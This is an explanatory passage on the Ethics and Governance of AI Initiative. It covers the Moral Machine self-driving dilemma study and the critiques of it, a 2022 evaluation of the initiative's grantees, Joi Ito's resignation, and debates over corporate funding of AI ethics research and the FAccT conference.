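Visitors to the site had to choose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers varied these features together over many dilemmas, which let them estimate how much each one affected visitors' choices.

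"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. All else being equal, the chance of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing an old one. People also tended to favour women, the fit, the lawful and those of higher status.

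The researchers then looked for groups of countries with similar preferences, using the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They found three:

- The Western group included North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern group included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and had a much weaker preference for the young.
- The Southern group included Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It had a weaker preference for people over pets, and stronger ones for women and the fit.

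People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers. These patterns suggest that the answers reflected real differences between countries. But the participants chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues accept that these participants may not represent their countries.

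Critics' more serious objection was that the game forced people to discriminate. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program a car. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when others could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Bigman and Gray compared the original method to making people choose between killing black and white pedestrians, which might reveal a racial bias but wouldn't show that anyone wanted cars to discriminate by race.

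In a published reply, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. They could choose equality by setting a slider to the middle. Most still favoured the young and the lawful, as well as people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. But equality was the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status. The team acknowledged that the dilemmas had given a different result for social status.

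The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Neither has good evidence that people, when asked directly, want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. They still disagree about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. The sliders don't fully resolve this, because they often started at a position the software had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and that starting position may have influenced the answers.

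Even if the public had a settled preference for saving the young, it would not follow that regulators should require it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction by age in 2017, and Awad and colleagues didn't ask it to reverse that position. They argued only that officials should know what the public thinks and be ready to explain their decisions when they disagree with it.

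The dilemmas are also a poor model of driving. Characters' ages and occupations were always known, and one group always died. Real cars have to act on uncertain information, and they far more often make small choices about risk, such as how much room to give a cyclist when moving over would bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. Awad and colleagues mention such choices in their introduction, but the Moral Machine did not include them.

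## Influence on AI ethics, and the charge of serving industry

Few of the initiative's other projects became as well known as the Moral Machine. As the money ran out, the Miami Foundation and the donors wanted to know what all 39 grantees had achieved, so the foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to find out.

### The 2022 evaluation

Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents that the foundation gave them, including grantees' proposals, accounts and final reports. They interviewed 30 people: 25 from the grantees, three from the anchor institutions and two from outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, and eight answered.

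The initiative had started without a written theory of change, an account of how its founders expected the spending to achieve their aims. The evaluators had to reconstruct one and judge the grants against it. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell what would have happened without the money. The 59 finalists who lost the news challenge might have served as a comparison group for that small part of the programme.

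They found more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic ones, 31% had five or fewer citations and 33% had 100 or more. Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked a specific change in policy or business practice to their work. Seven grantees, which had received a total of $1.4 million, reported no effects beyond the papers, prototypes and other things they had produced.

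Most of these examples come from the grantees themselves, who had a reason to take credit. Some also had reasons to keep quiet, such as non-disclosure agreements with technology companies. The count of ten could therefore be too high or too low.

The best evidence of influence comes from cases where an institution explained why it changed its behaviour. Amazon gave its reasons when it adopted the Oxford researchers' fairness measure, as courts do in their rulings. A New Jersey court cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation's work in *New Jersey v. Pickett*. A federal court in Pennsylvania then cited that ruling and agreed with the foundation's arguments in *US v. Ellis*. The foundation also helped win an order requiring a company to show defence lawyers the code of the DNA software that implicated their client.

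Mozilla's examples are much weaker. It reported that its fellows had contributed to Twitter's and Pinterest's bans on political advertising, but acknowledged that it was difficult to attribute the bans directly to their work. Many other people were pressing the platforms to act at the time.

The Media Lab reported that a member of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had called the Moral Machine important to the commission's guidelines. The commission finished before the researchers published their main results, and it did not adopt the preference of the site's visitors for saving younger people. If the project helped, it probably did so by raising the question of whom a self-driving car should save.

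Etulain and colleagues write that the public-sector changes were all local and in the United States, but some of their own examples were national or international. Canada's federal government proposed requiring algorithmic impact assessments, which AI Now had developed as a way for public agencies to examine their software. Berkman Klein advised the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and linked that advice to AI principles that 42 countries adopted. Hwang expected cities and states to lead, but the grantees' record fits that expectation less closely than the evaluators' summary suggests.

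### What the money helped to build

One of the initiative's smaller grants had the most visible legacy. It gave Cornell University $166,714 to turn FAT ML, a small workshop attached to machine-learning conferences, into a conference of its own. The conference, now called FAccT, received a record 985 submissions for its ninth meeting, in Montréal in June 2026, up 21% from the year before, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026).

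The field was already growing quickly when the grant arrived. The organisers had planned to maintain an annotated bibliography of research on fairness, but they told the evaluators that within a year this had become "both unnecessary and practically impossible". Somebody would probably have started a similar conference before long, so the grant may have had more effect on when the conference began and who ran it than on whether there was one.

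The Markup used its $750,000 grant to hire staff and raise more money, and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended in April 2019. It began publishing in 2020. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, acquired it in April 2024. All 28 of The Markup's employees kept their jobs, according to Axios' *California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup* (2024). CalMatters (2024) planned to combine the two newsrooms, and its staff page still used The Markup's name in 2026.

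The AI Now Institute received $662,000 while it was part of New York University. It has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no money from companies. It still has access to policymakers. Its staff testified before committees of both houses of Congress in June 2026, and in October New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, spoke at an event it co-hosted.

The other two were at an earlier stage when Etulain and colleagues examined them. The Data Nutrition Project had a part-time team in 2022. With Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, it had found that none of the major dermatology datasets it assessed properly represented the range of human skin colours. GovAI had used its $250,000 to study AI experts' views on the technology's ethics and governance. It had also surveyed public opinion but had not yet published the results.

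The evaluators found that the two anchor institutions, Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, did not sustain their collaboration, and that nobody had made an official effort to bring the funded projects together. The centres' 2017 proposal had promised a "common roof" for people from universities, civil society and industry. The evaluators blamed the initiative's structure and incentives. Each centre had its own annual grant, so neither depended on the other for project funding.

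By 2022 the three AI ethics courses that the centres had reported also seemed to have stopped. The Assembly fellowships continued as part of Harvard's new Institute for Rebooting Social Media.

### Joi Ito's resignation

Ito, who directed the Media Lab and was a principal of the fund, resigned from MIT in 2019 after the public learned of his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking underage girls. Ito had accepted Epstein's money for the Media Lab and his own venture funds after Epstein pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge. The New Yorker reported that Ito had also taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records.

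The Epstein affair damaged the credibility of a programme that asked companies and governments to be more open about how they used AI, because one of its leaders had concealed where some of his laboratory's money came from. Epstein is not among the initiative's listed donors, and the affair does not make any of the funded research wrong.

The affair also drew attention to Ito's other positions. He resigned from the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the initiative's donors, which he had helped govern while heading one of the initiative's two largest recipients. No published account connects Hwang's departure, also in 2019, with the affair.

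### Ochigame's argument

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student, worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and left on 15 August 2019, immediately after Ito's first public apology. That December, he made a broader complaint in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), published in The Intercept. He argued that technology companies had promoted academic work on AI ethics to avoid laws that would restrict their products, and that Ito and the initiative had helped them.

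Ochigame distinguishes three ways to regulate a technology:

- no law at all, with companies following voluntary ethical principles;
- moderate laws that encourage or require technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, without much effect on profits;
- restrictive laws that limit or ban the technology's use.

Companies prefer voluntary principles or moderate laws. Large firms may even prefer moderate laws to none, because they can afford compliance specialists and smaller rivals often can't. Ochigame's main example is facial recognition. By the end of 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned city government from using it, while Microsoft was lobbying for milder laws that would require tests for bias. In his view, research on "ethical AI" helped the companies by treating discrimination as a fault that engineers could fix.

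Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded group that the Media Lab had joined. California had passed a bill, S.B. 10, that would end cash bail and expand the use of pretrial risk assessment, and that directed the state's Judicial Council to address bias in the software. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the council. Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected that the draft accepted the software and only recommended better data and testing, while their own research had led them to oppose its use.

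The final statement added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". He and his colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that it watered down their objections, but the Media Lab stayed.

Ochigame acknowledges that none of the Partnership's major companies sold software for bail decisions, and he thinks this made the concession easy for them. The episode is therefore better evidence that the Partnership preferred technical fixes than that it did so for profit. Access Now, one of the initiative's grantees, also criticized the Partnership when it resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the group changed its member companies' attitudes.

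Ochigame says much less about Hwang. He notes that the fund's first director had been Google's "global public policy lead" for AI, but doesn't name Hwang or identify a grant Hwang approved or blocked. A former Google employee might go easy on the company, or might know better than most people where its claims were weak. Only Hwang's decisions could show which he did, and there is little public record of them. Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

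### Grants that supported bans

Some of the initiative's money supported advocacy for the restrictive laws that Ochigame wanted. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts received $500,000, the fourth-largest grant outside the anchor institutions. It used the money to hire a policy lawyer and ran the "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" campaign, which combined public education, requests for government records and testimony for a statewide moratorium on government use of the technology.

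Etulain and colleagues say the campaign contributed to eight local bans in Massachusetts, although they also quote the ACLU's own figure of seven. They don't name the towns, but Somerville, one of Ochigame's four examples, was probably among them. The state legislature also ordered a study of tighter rules, and in October 2021 Boston's city council voted unanimously to put surveillance technology under its oversight.

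The ACLU would probably have opposed face surveillance even without the grant, but it told the evaluators that the new lawyer gave it the capacity to run the statewide campaign and win the local bans. Most grantees made less specific claims.

The anchor institutions also opposed the quick adoption of risk scores. They helped write a letter urging the Massachusetts legislature to study the software more thoroughly, and they reported that legislators changed a bill as they had recommended. Ito and Zittrain had co-written the paper that challenged the purpose of these scores. Ochigame and his colleagues' objections to the Partnership's statement came from within one of the anchor institutions.

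These examples rule out the strongest version of the charge, that the initiative existed to protect companies from restrictive laws, but a weaker version is harder to dismiss. The four advocacy groups among the grantees received about $1.2 million, or 5% of the money, while most of the rest went to universities. Some of the academic work, including the Oxford measure that Amazon adopted, was the kind Ochigame expected companies to welcome. The University of California, Berkeley, also received $400,000 to make automated decisions fairer and easier to explain.

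The disagreement is partly about whether research on bias makes bans less likely. Such research can help a company improve its software and keep selling it. But it can also give campaigners a reason to seek a ban, and one of the fact sheets the ACLU of Massachusetts published during its campaign was about face surveillance and racial bias.

The main donors made their fortunes in technology, which raises a related suspicion. Yet the initiative supported a campaign for bans while Microsoft, on whose board Hoffman sat, was lobbying for milder measures. Omidyar also funded The Intercept, as it disclosed, so his money supported both the initiative and the publication of the attack on it.

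In December 2018 Ochigame himself had seen the donors as a source of independence. He told Ito that if tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals didn't let them take a bold position, he didn't know what would. He complained then that Ito had the freedom to break with the companies and didn't use it.

### Industry money in the wider field

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar charge before Ochigame. In April 2019 he accused companies of "ethics washing", or paying for ethical debate to delay regulation. His main example was Facebook's $7.5 million gift for an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that the centre had no obligation to Facebook, and that what mattered was the work's effect on policy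 and society, whatever the company's motives.

Lütge's answer is unpersuasive because companies can influence research without giving orders. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) describe how tobacco companies paid for sound research on questions that didn't threaten them, such as how heredity affects cancer, and then cited it to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The companies did this by choosing which scientists to support, and no scientist had to lie.

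Young and colleagues' example from AI is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited Pymetrics, a firm that sold software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics helped pay for the audit and agreed on its limits with the researchers, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The case is troubling, but FAccT published Young and colleagues' criticism of it a year later, which a fully captured conference probably would not have done.

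Ochigame's article has since become part of the academic literature. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted it in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), and Parviainen builds on it in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*. Parviainen also cites Yochai Benkler, who argued in 2019 that universities abandon their critical role when they take the industry's money to study practices central to its business. Benkler co-wrote *Network Propaganda*, a book on American political media that came out of the initiative's research.

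Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, goes further, stating that big technology companies fund almost all research on AI ethics. The initiative's $23 million is an exception, but many of its grantees had other funders, including technology companies. Google had paid for some AI ethics research at the Oxford Internet Institute. Data & Society had started with money from Microsoft, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had given to AI Now before it stopped taking corporate donations. The initiative's grants reduced these organisations' dependence on companies but did not end it.

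The same is true of FAccT. It raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, more than twice the initiative's whole grant, and 71% of that money came from companies, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt 2023). Luminate, one of the initiative's donors, gave $75,000, as did Amazon, Sony AI and DeepMind. The conference's steering committee had rejected Google and Meta as sponsors that year, but the conference still took money from DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company.

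Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say in choosing papers, speakers or committees, and their money goes into a general fund. These rules stop sponsors from buying a place on the programme, but do less to reduce the conference's reliance on sponsorship, which covered nearly half of its costs in 2022.

Barocas and Hildebrandt doubt that replacing corporate sponsors with foundations would solve the problem. They point out that many foundations were built on industry fortunes and invest in the companies whose sponsorship a conference might want to avoid. They add that academic conferences can raise money from companies and governments, while advocacy groups often can't, so conferences should perhaps leave foundation grants to those groups. That argument counts against the initiative's choices, since it gave universities about 15 times as much as it gave advocacy groups.
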